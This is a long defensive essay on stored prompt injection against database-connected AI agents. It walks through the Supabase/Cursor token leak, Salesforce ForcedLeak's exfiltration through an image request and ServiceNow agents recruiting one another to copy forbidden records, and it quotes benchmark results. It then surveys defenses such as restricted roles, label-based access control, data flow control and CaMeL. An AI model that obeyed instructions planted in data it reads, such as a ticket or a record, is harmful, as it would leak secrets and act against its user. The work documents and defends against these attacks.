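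The desk can keep stored text from influencing the model by never returning query results to it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. The model turns a request into one of several prepared actions, such as an SQL query with placeholders, and ordinary software shows the result to the user. This works well for a customer who wants a list of open tickets. But a customer who asks why a refund is late would get the messages on ticket 102 and have to find the reason in them.

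## What happens when the hostile text is already stored in the database?

The support desk's agent has to read `ticket_messages` to tell customer 1 why a refund is late, and anyone with an account can write to that table. A stored injection is a message in the table that leads the agent to do something its user never asked for.

### From a contact form to somebody else's session

Customer 2 writes a hostile message in ticket 103 through the ordinary contact form, and the desk correctly saves it as text. When a staff member later asks the agent about recent complaints, the agent reads the message along with the others. If it follows the instructions in the message, its next query does what customer 2 wants, and the database runs the query because it comes from a session with staff rights.

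Customer 2 has in effect borrowed the access of whoever was using the agent. Let $R(a)$ be the data that the message's author $a$ may read, and $R(b)$ the data that the agent can read in the session of its user $b$. The attack can expose

$$R(b) \setminus R(a),$$

which is everything the agent can read in that session but the author can't. When customer 2 types a hostile question in their own session, $a$ and $b$ are the same person and this set is empty. Someone who stores a message can't choose who will read it, but can wait for a reader with a lot of access.

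AppOmni, a company that secures business software, calls this "second-order prompt injection". The name recalls second-order SQL injection, in which a stored username causes harm when a later page pastes it into a query. Checking the text when someone submits the form doesn't help much against either attack, because the harm depends on what a later program does with the text. A programmer can fix the SQL attack by correcting the line of code that pastes in the username, but stored prompt injection has no such line to correct, since the form, the table and the query that fetched the message all worked as intended.

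The effects of a stored prompt injection are less predictable than those of a stored SQL injection. An injected username changes the same query in the same way every time, whereas an agent may ignore a hostile message once and follow it later because the question or the surrounding messages are different. This uncertainty makes things harder for attackers as well as developers, since attackers usually can't see how the agent responded to a failed attempt.

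### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, researchers at the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a stored injection on a support system much like the desk's. The system ran on Supabase, a database hosting service, and its developer used the coding agent Cursor, which accessed the database through Supabase's MCP connector. According to Tansive, which makes software for running agents, the database had tables for tickets and messages, and a private table, `integration_tokens`, that held secret keys.

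Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three ways into this database:

| Who | Role | What the role could do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, as a customer | `anon` | Create their own ticket and messages |
| Support staff | A limited support role | See tickets and reply to them, but not read sensitive tables |
| The developer's agent | `service_role` | Run any SQL on any table, exempt from row-level security |

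The attacker opened a ticket and wrote a message that contained instructions for the agent. The developer later asked Cursor for the latest open ticket. The agent loaded the schema and fetched the ticket's messages, which included the instructions. It then ran two queries, one to read every row of `integration_tokens` and one to add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker reloaded the ticket page and saw the keys.

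The message extracted the keys because the person with the most access in the company used an agent to read mail from strangers. The same message could not have extracted them through the support staff's role, which had no access to the keys.

Pomerium calls row-level security irrelevant to this case because "the agent never uses an RLS-protected role". That is true, but the mistake was giving the agent the wrong login. If the agent had connected under the support role, the query for the keys would have failed no matter how badly the message misled the model.

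Pomerium sells a gateway that sits between agents and the systems they use, and it considers a central gateway "the only viable architectural choice". A gateway can block queries on `integration_tokens`, but the database can do the same without extra software if nobody grants the agent's role access to that table. Pomerium also suggests filters that scan incoming text for imperative verbs. These would have the same weakness as the old SQL blocklists, because honest customers also write things like "cancel my order".

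### Three conditions for theft

A few weeks before the demonstration became widely known, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described the conditions that make this kind of theft possible. An agent is at risk if it can read private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. In the demonstration, the private data was `integration_tokens`, the untrusted content was the ticket, and the agent could send information out through an ordinary support reply.

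Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that attacks of this kind usually depend on a user combining several connectors. Supabase's connector met all three conditions by itself, since one tool could read the ticket, read the keys and write the reply. A developer looking for a dangerous combination of tools would therefore not have found one.

Willison argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the conditions, because "99% is a failing grade" when an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%. The agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove, and most companies that have fixed such flaws did so by blocking it. But Willison also says the ways to send data out are almost limitless. Any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click can carry stolen data.

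The three conditions apply to data theft, but stored text can cause other harms. A message can get an agent to close every ticket if the agent has write permission, even without access to private data or a way to send data out. A message can also get an agent to repeat a false answer, which requires no write permission and does harm if a staff member believes it. Developers who only stop the agent from sending data out are still exposed to both.

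A database can limit some of these conditions better than others. Grants and row policies can precisely restrict which private data the agent reads. They also control whether data can leave through the database itself, but not through email or a web page. Untrusted content is the hardest to remove, because the desk's agent would be useless if it couldn't read what customers write.

### Supabase's reply

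Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* appeared in September 2025. Its author had at first disputed the setup, because Supabase meant the connector for building and testing applications. But many people who build software with AI have no separate test database or security team and work directly on live data. Supabase accepted this as "the new reality".

The reply also clarified that no Supabase customer had reported a leak through the connector, and that the connector did not disable row-level security, although it could run with a login that had higher privileges. Neither point conflicts with the demonstration, in which the agent had such a login.

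By then, Supabase had added options for developers to put the connector in read-only mode, restrict it to a single project and turn off groups of tools. It had also started wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. Supabase tested this warning on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

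Supabase's main advice was to "never connect AI agents directly to production data". That is good advice for a developer's tool, but it doesn't help the support desk, whose agent exists to answer questions about real tickets. For anyone who has to use real data, Supabase recommends the read-only mode, which runs every query as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the database itself enforces the restriction. Supabase says that by July 2026 the mode also disabled the connector's other tools for making changes, such as those that create projects or delete branches.

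Read-only mode is still optional, although the connector address that Supabase's dashboard generates includes the setting. Progress on narrower permissions has been slower. The September reply promised access tokens with limits on individual tools and data, but in May 2026 Supabase still instructed developers registering an application by hand to grant it write access to every available scope.

Supabase also recommends that users approve each tool call and warns that they will tire of doing so. In the demonstration, a careful developer could have caught the attack at the approval step, because showing a ticket doesn't require reading a table of keys.

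### Salesforce: a way out through an image

Two cases from the same year involved widely used business products. One involved Agentforce, a Salesforce platform that lets companies run agents on their customer relationship data. In July 2025, Noma Security reported an attack on the platform that it named ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) relays Noma's account.

The attack started with a Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on their websites to collect details from possible customers, or leads. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process new leads, it also followed those instructions, collecting sensitive information about other leads and sending it to an outside server in a request for an image.

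Salesforce had a list of trusted domains for such requests, but one of them had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done with the domain, not an actual theft. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and, by 8 September, had stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

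A read-only database role would not have stopped this attack, because the agent only had to read the leads and request an image. Salesforce's fix blocks requests to domains that are not on a trusted list, so it would work even if the model still followed the hostile instructions. However, it depends on someone keeping that list up to date.

### ServiceNow: an agent that recruits another

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of broken laptops. Aaron Costello of AppOmni tested its Now Assist agents with a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user put instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then used an agent that categorized tickets. It couldn't carry out the instructions alone, so it called on a second agent that could read and change records. The two agents copied the contents of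 a forbidden ticket into the attacker's own ticket.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow replied that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

The agents ran with the rights of the person using them, in this case an administrator, so they could read almost anything. Having separate agents didn't limit the damage either, because ServiceNow by default put agents from the same channel in one team and let them find each other. AppOmni recommends small teams of agents that share a single task, and human supervision of any tool that can change records or send email.

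### The Supabase attack under five settings

The demonstration would have ended differently if the developer had restricted the agent. The table compares five settings, each used alone. Its entries are inferred from how the mechanisms work, not from an experiment.

| Setting | Do the keys reach the attacker's ticket? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt rule | Less often | Anything the login allows, whenever the model fails to follow the rule |
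| A read-only role | No | The keys leave by another route |
| No grant on `integration_tokens` | No | Other customers' messages leak |
| The customer's own identity | No | Changes to the attacker's own ticket |
| Separate agents for reading tickets and querying | No, if only fixed values pass between them | A misleading summary of the ticket |

False answers remain possible in every row.

If the developer keeps `service_role` but adds a prompt rule against reading `integration_tokens` or following instructions in tickets, the model will probably obey it most of the time. When it doesn't, the attack succeeds as before. The warning that Supabase wraps around query results has the same weakness.

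A prompt rule is still the most direct remedy for false answers. The developer could tell the model to attribute anything it learns from a ticket to whoever wrote it. For example, "The customer writes that a manager approved the refund" is accurate even if no manager approved it.

With a read-only role, the database rejects the query that would post the keys in the ticket. But the agent has already read the keys, and they stay in its history for the rest of the session. If the agent has another tool that reaches the outside world, the attacker may be able to use it to get the keys out, as the Salesforce case shows. The keys can also get out through staff. An agent that can't post replies will probably draft replies for staff to send, and someone in a hurry may not check every line.

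Willison notes that read-only mode removes the attacker's way of getting data out. This is true of the Supabase connector by itself, but not necessarily of the whole session, because an agent in a programming tool usually has several other tools, and one of them might be able to send the data out.

If the agent uses an ordinary role that can access only the tickets and messages, with no grant on the secrets table, its query for the keys fails with a permission error. The keys never enter the prompt, so the agent can't leak them through any channel. The error may also alert the developer, who wouldn't expect one after asking for a ticket.

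The agent's database role can still read every customer's messages and post replies, so an attacker could write a message telling the agent to include other customers' messages in its reply. Support messages often contain secrets because customers paste in passwords and card numbers unprompted, and restricting access to the table of keys doesn't protect any keys typed into a message.

**The customer's own identity.** The desk could have the agent open ticket 103 with customer 2's rights, even when a staff member makes the request. The agent can then read only what customer 2, who wrote the message, can read, so $R(b) = R(a)$. The agent might still post a reply, but the reply couldn't contain anything from the database that customer 2 couldn't already see. This assumes that the application sets the identity where the agent's SQL can't change it.

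To summarize a week of complaints, the desk would have to run the agent once for each customer and combine the results. One of those results could still contain hostile text, so whatever combines them should also have very little access.

The desk also has to use the right person's identity. The staff member's would not have prevented the leak of other customers' messages, since staff are allowed to read them all. A similar problem arises when the customer is a company with many users. Policies that separate one company's rows from another's don't stop a company's own users from planting instructions in its records, as Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. A junior employee could leave a message containing instructions that the agent later carries out with the access of the company's administrator.

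**Separate agents.** In this arrangement, one agent reads messages but can't query anything else, and another queries the database but never sees text from customers. The database can enforce the separation with two roles:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, body) ON ticket_messages TO message_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status) ON tickets TO record_query;
```

The second command omits the `subject` column because customers write the subjects of their tickets. For the same reason, `record_query` cannot read customers' names. A developer has to check who can write to every text column, since missing one would let hostile text reach the querying agent.

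Everything else depends on what passes between the two agents. If the reader can send only one of eight fixed topics, and ordinary code rejects anything else, a hostile message can affect the querying agent only by changing the topic, which carries at most

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

of information. That is too little to name a table or describe a query. If the reader can write a free-text summary, it can pass the hostile instructions along, and the separation achieves much less. ServiceNow's agents could hand each other whole tasks.

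Only the restricted version gives a guarantee, but it makes the querying agent less useful. When a customer mentions an earlier order or an error code, the querying agent won't know about it unless the developer created a field for that detail in advance.

The agent may repeat customer 2's false claim about a refund even if it has a read-only role, cannot access the keys, or runs with customer 2's own rights, because in each case it can still read the message.

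The database can help if it keeps trusted records in tables that customers can't write to. The desk could record refund approvals in a table that only the managers' software can change, and have the agent check it before saying anything about a refund. A program could even make that check every time. But most claims in a support message, such as when a fault began, have no trusted record to check against.

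### How often do current models follow stored instructions?

Published tests of current models mostly cover agents in general, not database agents, but they include instructions hidden in data that the agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition on such attacks, run by the security company Gray Swan with several leading AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that some attempts succeeded against every model.

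Gray Swan also has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks that arrive through outside content. The Decoder reports results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026. They show how often attackers succeeded when they had 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

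These rates are low and have continued to improve. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same benchmark. Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. However, an attack that worked in 2.3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all 129.

The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A developer who connects the same model to a support database may not have the same safeguards.

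How the hostile text arrives also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers wrote to it directly but failed more often when the attack came through tools and external content. A developer choosing a model for the support desk should therefore look at the figures for tools, even if the company displays those for chat more prominently.

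Reco, a security vendor, published a test closer to the support desk. Its agent ran on Claude Fable 5 and worked with sales records. A prompt rule told it to treat the contents of records as data and never follow instructions in them. A note in one record contained an instruction to look up deals with an unrelated company. Fable 5 made the query and presented it to the user as a helpful check. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how such a failure can look like good service. Row policies that limited the session to the relevant customer would have blocked the query, whatever reason the model gave for it.

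A support desk may also give an attacker far more than 15 attempts. If a hostile message has a probability $p$ of working each time an agent reads it, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent readings is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 readings, that comes to 63%. Real readings aren't independent, since a model that has resisted a message once will probably resist it again. The true figure for a single message could therefore be much lower. An attacker who varies the wording gets closer to independent attempts. The desk can reduce $n$ by limiting how many tickets a new account may open in a day. It should also delete a hostile message or hide it from agents as soon as somebody recognizes it, because otherwise every later agent that opens the ticket will read it.

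## Can a database control where its data goes after it is read?

Suppose the company adds a table named `help_articles`, whose contents appear on its public website. The agent reads `ticket_messages` to find out what customers struggle with, then inserts articles that answer the common questions. Its role needs one grant to read messages and another to insert articles. Together, those grants also allow this:

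```sql
INSERT INTO help_articles (body)
SELECT body FROM ticket_messages WHERE ticket_id = 103;
```

Customer 2's message is now on the website, and the database has applied its rules correctly. Copying from table $A$ to table $B$ needs only the permissions for reading one and writing the other:

$$\mathrm{Perm}(\text{copy } A \text{ to } B) = \mathrm{Perm}(\text{read } A) \cup \mathrm{Perm}(\text{write } B).$$

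If a role can read data and write elsewhere, no grant can forbid it from copying the data there. The agent in the Supabase demonstration had both permissions, since it could read the keys and post replies. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives a medical example in which a hospital may let a physician see customer profiles and health records but forbid combining them unless the patient has consented.

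### Labels on data and users

The classical answer is mandatory access control. An administrator labels all users and data, and the system enforces fixed rules that users can't waive, whereas ordinary grants let a table's owner decide who can use it. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, developed the mathematical basis for the best-known version of this approach.

A label combines a level, such as "secret", with a set of categories, such as the projects the data concerns. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agents, builds on two rules from this tradition:

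- **No read up:** a user or program can read data only if its own label dominates the data's label.
- **No write down:** it can write only to places whose label dominates its own.

If a session $s$ reads $A$ and writes to $B$, the rules together require

$$L(A) \le L(s) \le L(B),$$

where $L$ is the label and $\le$ means "is dominated by". Data can therefore never move to a lower label.

The desk could label `help_articles` public, `ticket_messages` confidential and `integration_tokens` secret. An agent in a confidential session could read messages but not tokens, and it couldn't write to `help_articles`. This would hold even if the agent reworded a message before trying to publish it, because the rule applies to the session and doesn't depend on recognizing copied text. But the agent also couldn't publish an article about opening hours. To do that, it would need a new session labeled public,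 in which it couldn't read messages.

These rules protect only secrecy. A customer's message can still flow upward into a more sensitive table, although *SAFEFLOW* presents the rules as also keeping untrusted input out of trusted data. Preventing that flow requires Biba's model, which reverses these rules. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) summarizes the model as saying that data of low integrity must not influence actions that require higher integrity. For example, a customer's message shouldn't determine where a refund goes.

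### Why labels are hard to live with

Multilevel databases, which hold data with different labels in one system, had the same problem as row policies: rejecting a duplicate of a unique key reveals that a hidden row exists. Some systems therefore accepted the new row under the same key and showed each user the version for their level, which left two conflicting records in the database. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the rules also don't cover covert channels, such as signals hidden in a program's timing.

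Some databases still offer this kind of protection. Oracle Label Security stores a label with each row and compares it with the user's label. PostgreSQL has an optional module, `sepgsql`, that applies labels to tables and columns but not to rows. The hard part is keeping the labels correct as data and users change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which applies labels to agents and their tools, warns that adding an agent or user may require updating the policies. In the paper's tests, a language model assigned the labels and people checked them, because the details needed to assign them properly were often unavailable.

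Agents make the problem worse because a model mixes everything it reads. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affect a model's output, so a system has to assume that the output carries all their labels:

$$L(\text{output}) = L(x_1) \sqcup L(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup L(x_n),$$

where $\sqcup$ gives the lowest label that dominates both of its inputs. If each customer is a category, an agent that has read tickets 101 and 103 can no longer reply to either customer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that such conservative rules can stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks, and lists how finely to label a model's input as an open problem.

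Somebody therefore has to be able to lower a label. McLean (1987) argued that a model that never let labels change would be "too confining". But the protection then depends on each decision to lower a label being correct. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) leaves this decision to a separate call to a language model, which receives the protected records and the text the agent wants to send. The model should approve the text only if it is unrelated in meaning to the records. Any hostile text in the records also reaches the model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it.

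### Rules about the rows behind an answer

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes data flow control, which can be much more selective. For each row of a query's result, the database applies a policy to the input rows that contributed to it.

Researchers call this record of contributions provenance and write it as a formula. Suppose a query joins customers to their tickets and reports that customer 1 has two. If $c_1$ is the customer's row and $t_{101}$ and $t_{102}$ are the tickets, the provenance of that result is

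$$c_1 t_{101} + c_1 t_{102}.$$

Multiplication means that rows were joined, and addition means that the query combined several such matches. If the database counts the tickets before joining them to the customer, the formula is $c_1(t_{101} + t_{102})$ instead of $c_1t_{101} + c_1t_{102}$. The query result is the same, but a policy that counts symbols would get three for the first formula and four for the second. Summers and colleagues therefore expand the formula first, so that a policy doesn't depend on how the database ran the query.

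If $M(o)$ is the expanded list of contributions to a result row $o$, and $B$ is the policy's test, the database returns

$$\{\, o \in Q(D) : B(M(o)) \,\}.$$

A row policy filters the data before a query uses it, whereas this filters the results according to how the query used the data.

One of their examples enforces a minimum group size, since US guidance requires at least three people behind each figure in a public report. Suppose the desk's agent publishes the number of tickets on each topic. In their policy language, the rule would look roughly like this:

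```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT count(distinct customer_id) >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

A program enforces it by rewriting each query before the database runs it, as INGRES did for row rules:

```sql
-- as the agent writes it
SELECT topic, count(*) FROM tickets GROUP BY topic;

-- as the database runs it
SELECT topic, count(*) FROM tickets GROUP BY topic
HAVING count(DISTINCT customer_id) >= 3;
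```

If one customer sent all ten tickets about a topic, that topic disappears from the result. The policy also removes every row from a plain list of tickets, because each ticket comes from a single customer. The desk should therefore apply the policy only to the role that prepares public reports, much as the example in *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies only to public users. The researchers acknowledge that subtracting one permitted total from another can still reveal a single customer's figure.

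### How much the checks cost

Recording full provenance can make a query thousands of times slower. Rewriting the query avoids most of that work, because the database calculates only what the policy needs, such as a count of customers. Summers and colleagues tested this on part of TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, with a policy that dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows of the main table. Rewriting added almost no time to most queries, and some ran faster. Methods that recorded provenance first had at least ten times the overhead.

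That test used a single simple policy. Summers and Wu later tested a successor named Passant on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, and again found almost no overhead on average. In their detailed test on one engine, DuckDB, only one query slowed down by 10% or more, a query that checks whether matching rows exist. Passant also handled a million policies of the same form without slowing down. For example, if every customer set a minimum group size, only the largest minimum would matter.

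Passant supports only monotonic queries, in which adding input rows can never remove a row from the result. A search for customers without tickets is not monotonic, since a new ticket can remove a customer from the list. Agents often run such queries, and a deployment would have to reject them or leave them unprotected.

Summers and Wu also compared Passant with language models. In one test, GPT-5.2 judged 1,000 proposed status changes without a mistake, but took about a hundred times as long as Passant. In another, Ang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an $F_1$ score of only 0.4 at deciding whether queries broke simple policies about averages. The models received only each query and the first 100 rows of its result, so they didn't have all the data the policies depended on. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the models' judgment, but it shows why the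 database should do this check.

### Stopping the copy

A Passant policy can also name a sink, a table that data may enter only under certain conditions. If `ticket_messages` had a column recording who wrote each message, the desk could allow only staff messages into its articles:

```
SOURCE ticket_messages SINK help_articles
CONSTRAINT ticket_messages.written_by = 'staff'
ON FAIL KILL
```

This blocks the copy at the start of this section, even though the role has both grants. But the agent could instead read customer 2's message in one query and type the text into the next:

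```sql
INSERT INTO help_articles (body)
VALUES ('...the text of the message...');
```

The second command doesn't mention `ticket_messages`, so the policy doesn't apply. Adding the word `REQUIRED` after `SOURCE` makes the database reject any article that doesn't draw on a row of `ticket_messages`. The agent then can't write an article in its own words, because the database can't connect those words to a row.

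Requiring a source works much better for structured data. In an example from Summers and Wu, an agent prepares a tax return by moving receipts into a table of business expenses. One policy rejects any expense that doesn't come from a real receipt, so the agent can't deduct a made-up Porsche purchase. Another prevents it from deducting more than half the cost of a meal.

### Who marks a message as safe?

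Summers and colleagues also propose a rule against stored injection. Every table gets a column named `sanitized`, which is false for anything users or agents write. The database drops any result row derived from a row where `sanitized` is still false, so unsanitized text never reaches a prompt.

The database can enforce this rule reliably, but only after someone decides which rows are safe. The researchers suggest checks such as validation by a user or a regular expression, which searches for a pattern in text. Pattern searches have the same weaknesses as the old blocklists, and a language model used as a checker can be misled. A person could read every message, but the desk wants an agent mainly to avoid that work.

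The safest mark records where a row came from. The contact form's software can record that a customer wrote a message without anyone having to judge the text correctly later. The agent's role should not have permission to change the mark, and anything the agent writes should start as unsanitized, since it may repeat a customer's words. The desk could then give an agent with powerful tools only rows written by staff.

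Even then, the rule as written removes more than necessary. If a staff member asks how many messages arrived today, the count draws on unsanitized rows, so the database drops it. A number can't carry an instruction, so a better policy would distinguish text from counts. An agent that gets an empty result may also report that no messages arrived, which is the same kind of error that row policies can cause.

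### Following data into other tools

Ang and colleagues say that a database's provenance is no longer enough once data moves into a prompt, a file or another program. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data flow control to agents by treating each tool call as a new row in a table. Software checks that row against the policies before the tool runs. If a policy rejects the call, the agent can try again by writing an SQL command that takes the tool's inputs from earlier results. For example, a product number for a repeat purchase would have to come from the user's order history. The software can then trace the number to the row that supplied it, which it could not do if the agent typed the number as text.

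On four benchmarks, the method reduced the average attack success rate across five open models from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On one of these benchmarks, ending the task at the first violation cut task success by 36 percentage points. A rejection message that gave a general warning cut it by about 10 points, while one that explained the violation raised it by 6.5.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote policies for each benchmark task, guided by examples that people had corrected, but a company can't write a policy for every question in advance. The system also relied on a language model to recognize attacks that appeared in the same document as information the agent needed.

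### CaMeL: values that carry their history

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and others in 2025, tracks values through a program that a model writes before it sees any data. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a staff member wants to email customer 2 a summary of ticket 103, the program might be:

```python
messages = read_messages(ticket_id=103)
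summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these messages", messages)
address = customer_email(ticket_id=103)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The model that writes this program receives only the staff member's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages. Customer 2 can therefore distort the summary but can't add a step to the program. Some earlier designs also protect the program by keeping data from the model that writes it.

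CaMeL's addition is an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. A value $v$ made from $v_1, \dots, v_n$ has

$$\mathrm{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \mathrm{sources}(v_i), \qquad \mathrm{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \mathrm{readers}(v_i).$$

Before sending the email, the interpreter can check that customer 2 may read the summary and that the address came from a trusted table. If the program had instead taken the address from the messages, customer 2 could have replaced it with somebody else's. The interpreter would trace the address to customer 2 and could block the email or ask the staff member to approve it. Willison's 2023 design, on which CaMeL builds, lacked this check.

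This works well for the weekly summary of complaints. Customer 1 and staff may read one message, and customer 2 and staff may read another, so only staff may read a summary of both. The agent can produce the summary for staff but can't email it to either customer.

### Results and costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The attacks didn't adapt to the models, so those two might do worse against an attacker who does adapt.

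CaMeL also made agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The program must specify in advance how to handle results the model hasn't seen. This is especially awkward when a task changes partway through, for example when a shop unexpectedly asks for a code it has sent by email. On a benchmark with such tasks, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped most attacks, but agents using it completed relatively few tasks.

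Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies about data, so the drop in performance they measured comes only from fixing the program in advance. Strict policies can reduce performance much more. *SPA* is a similar system that labels values for both secrecy and integrity. Girrens and Wang found that turning on its label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero but cut task success from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside information to choose an action, which people often want an agent to do. Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and Willison is nervous about leaving that to users.

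Nikolaou and colleagues reduce wasted work by checking the program before it runs. Their system can reject a program that gives a refund without first checking for approval, then show the model the path that breaks the rule so it can repair the program. *SPA* doesn't give its planner this feedback, because a model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. That is a risk if the policies have gaps, but the large gains from specific feedback in *Environment Steering* suggest that the risk is often worth taking.

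### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. A user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the database had no effect on the first two programs, but the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

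Their remedy, like a parameterized query, separates instructions from values in each request between agents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded, and average task success on the maintenance benchmark fell by only another 3.2 points.

### Results that an agent remembers

An agent's memory can carry data past the original permission check. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to find 12,400 high-value customers and saves the list. A marketing agent, which is not allowed to read incomes, later asks for high-value customers and gets the saved list. The list contains no incomes, but it reveals who earns a lot.

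They propose saving each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters behind it. If $C(a)$ is the set of columns behind a result $a$, $S$ the set of sensitive columns and $P(d)$ the columns that department $d$ may read, the memory returns $a$ only if

$$C(a) \cap S \subseteq P(d).$$

Otherwise the agent has to run a new query with its own permissions. If the lineage is complete, this rule makes the leak impossible. In simulations on two databases, memory without the rule had leak rates of 18.8% and 25.5%. The rule removed the leaks, but the share of requests that memory could answer fell from about 96% to 82%.

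Incomplete lineage weakens the protection. When the system recorded only half the columns, leak rates were still 16.3% and 10.3%. The researchers therefore extract lineage from each SQL query with SQLGlot, which had trouble with unusual PostgreSQL syntax in earlier tests. It can miss a sensitive column behind a view or inside a stored procedure. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that their system would then block too much instead of leaking, because it treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails. But if the parser records only a view's name, the system detects no failure, and the result could still leak. The database would be a better source of lineage because it stores the view definitions.

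Their only trial with a real agent consisted of nine requests to a small sample database. Nothing leaked, and the rule blocked two results. They call this a feasibility demonstration, "not evidence of production viability". Even complete lineage wouldn't help if somebody had already turned incomes into a "risk score" column without recording where the scores came from.

### What a company can use now

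Of these methods, only label-based access control is established in production databases. Passant is an open-source prototype, and the results for CaMeL and its successors come from benchmarks and small demonstrations. A company could build on the other systems, but it would have to write the policies and test them on its own work.

For `help_articles`, the desk can get much of the benefit from ordinary roles. The agent that sorts tickets every night already gives each one a topic from a fixed list. Another agent can read those topics and the company's product manuals and insert articles, but has no access to `ticket_messages`. It can write about the most common problems without seeing a customer's words. If an article needs a detail from a message, a staff member can add it.
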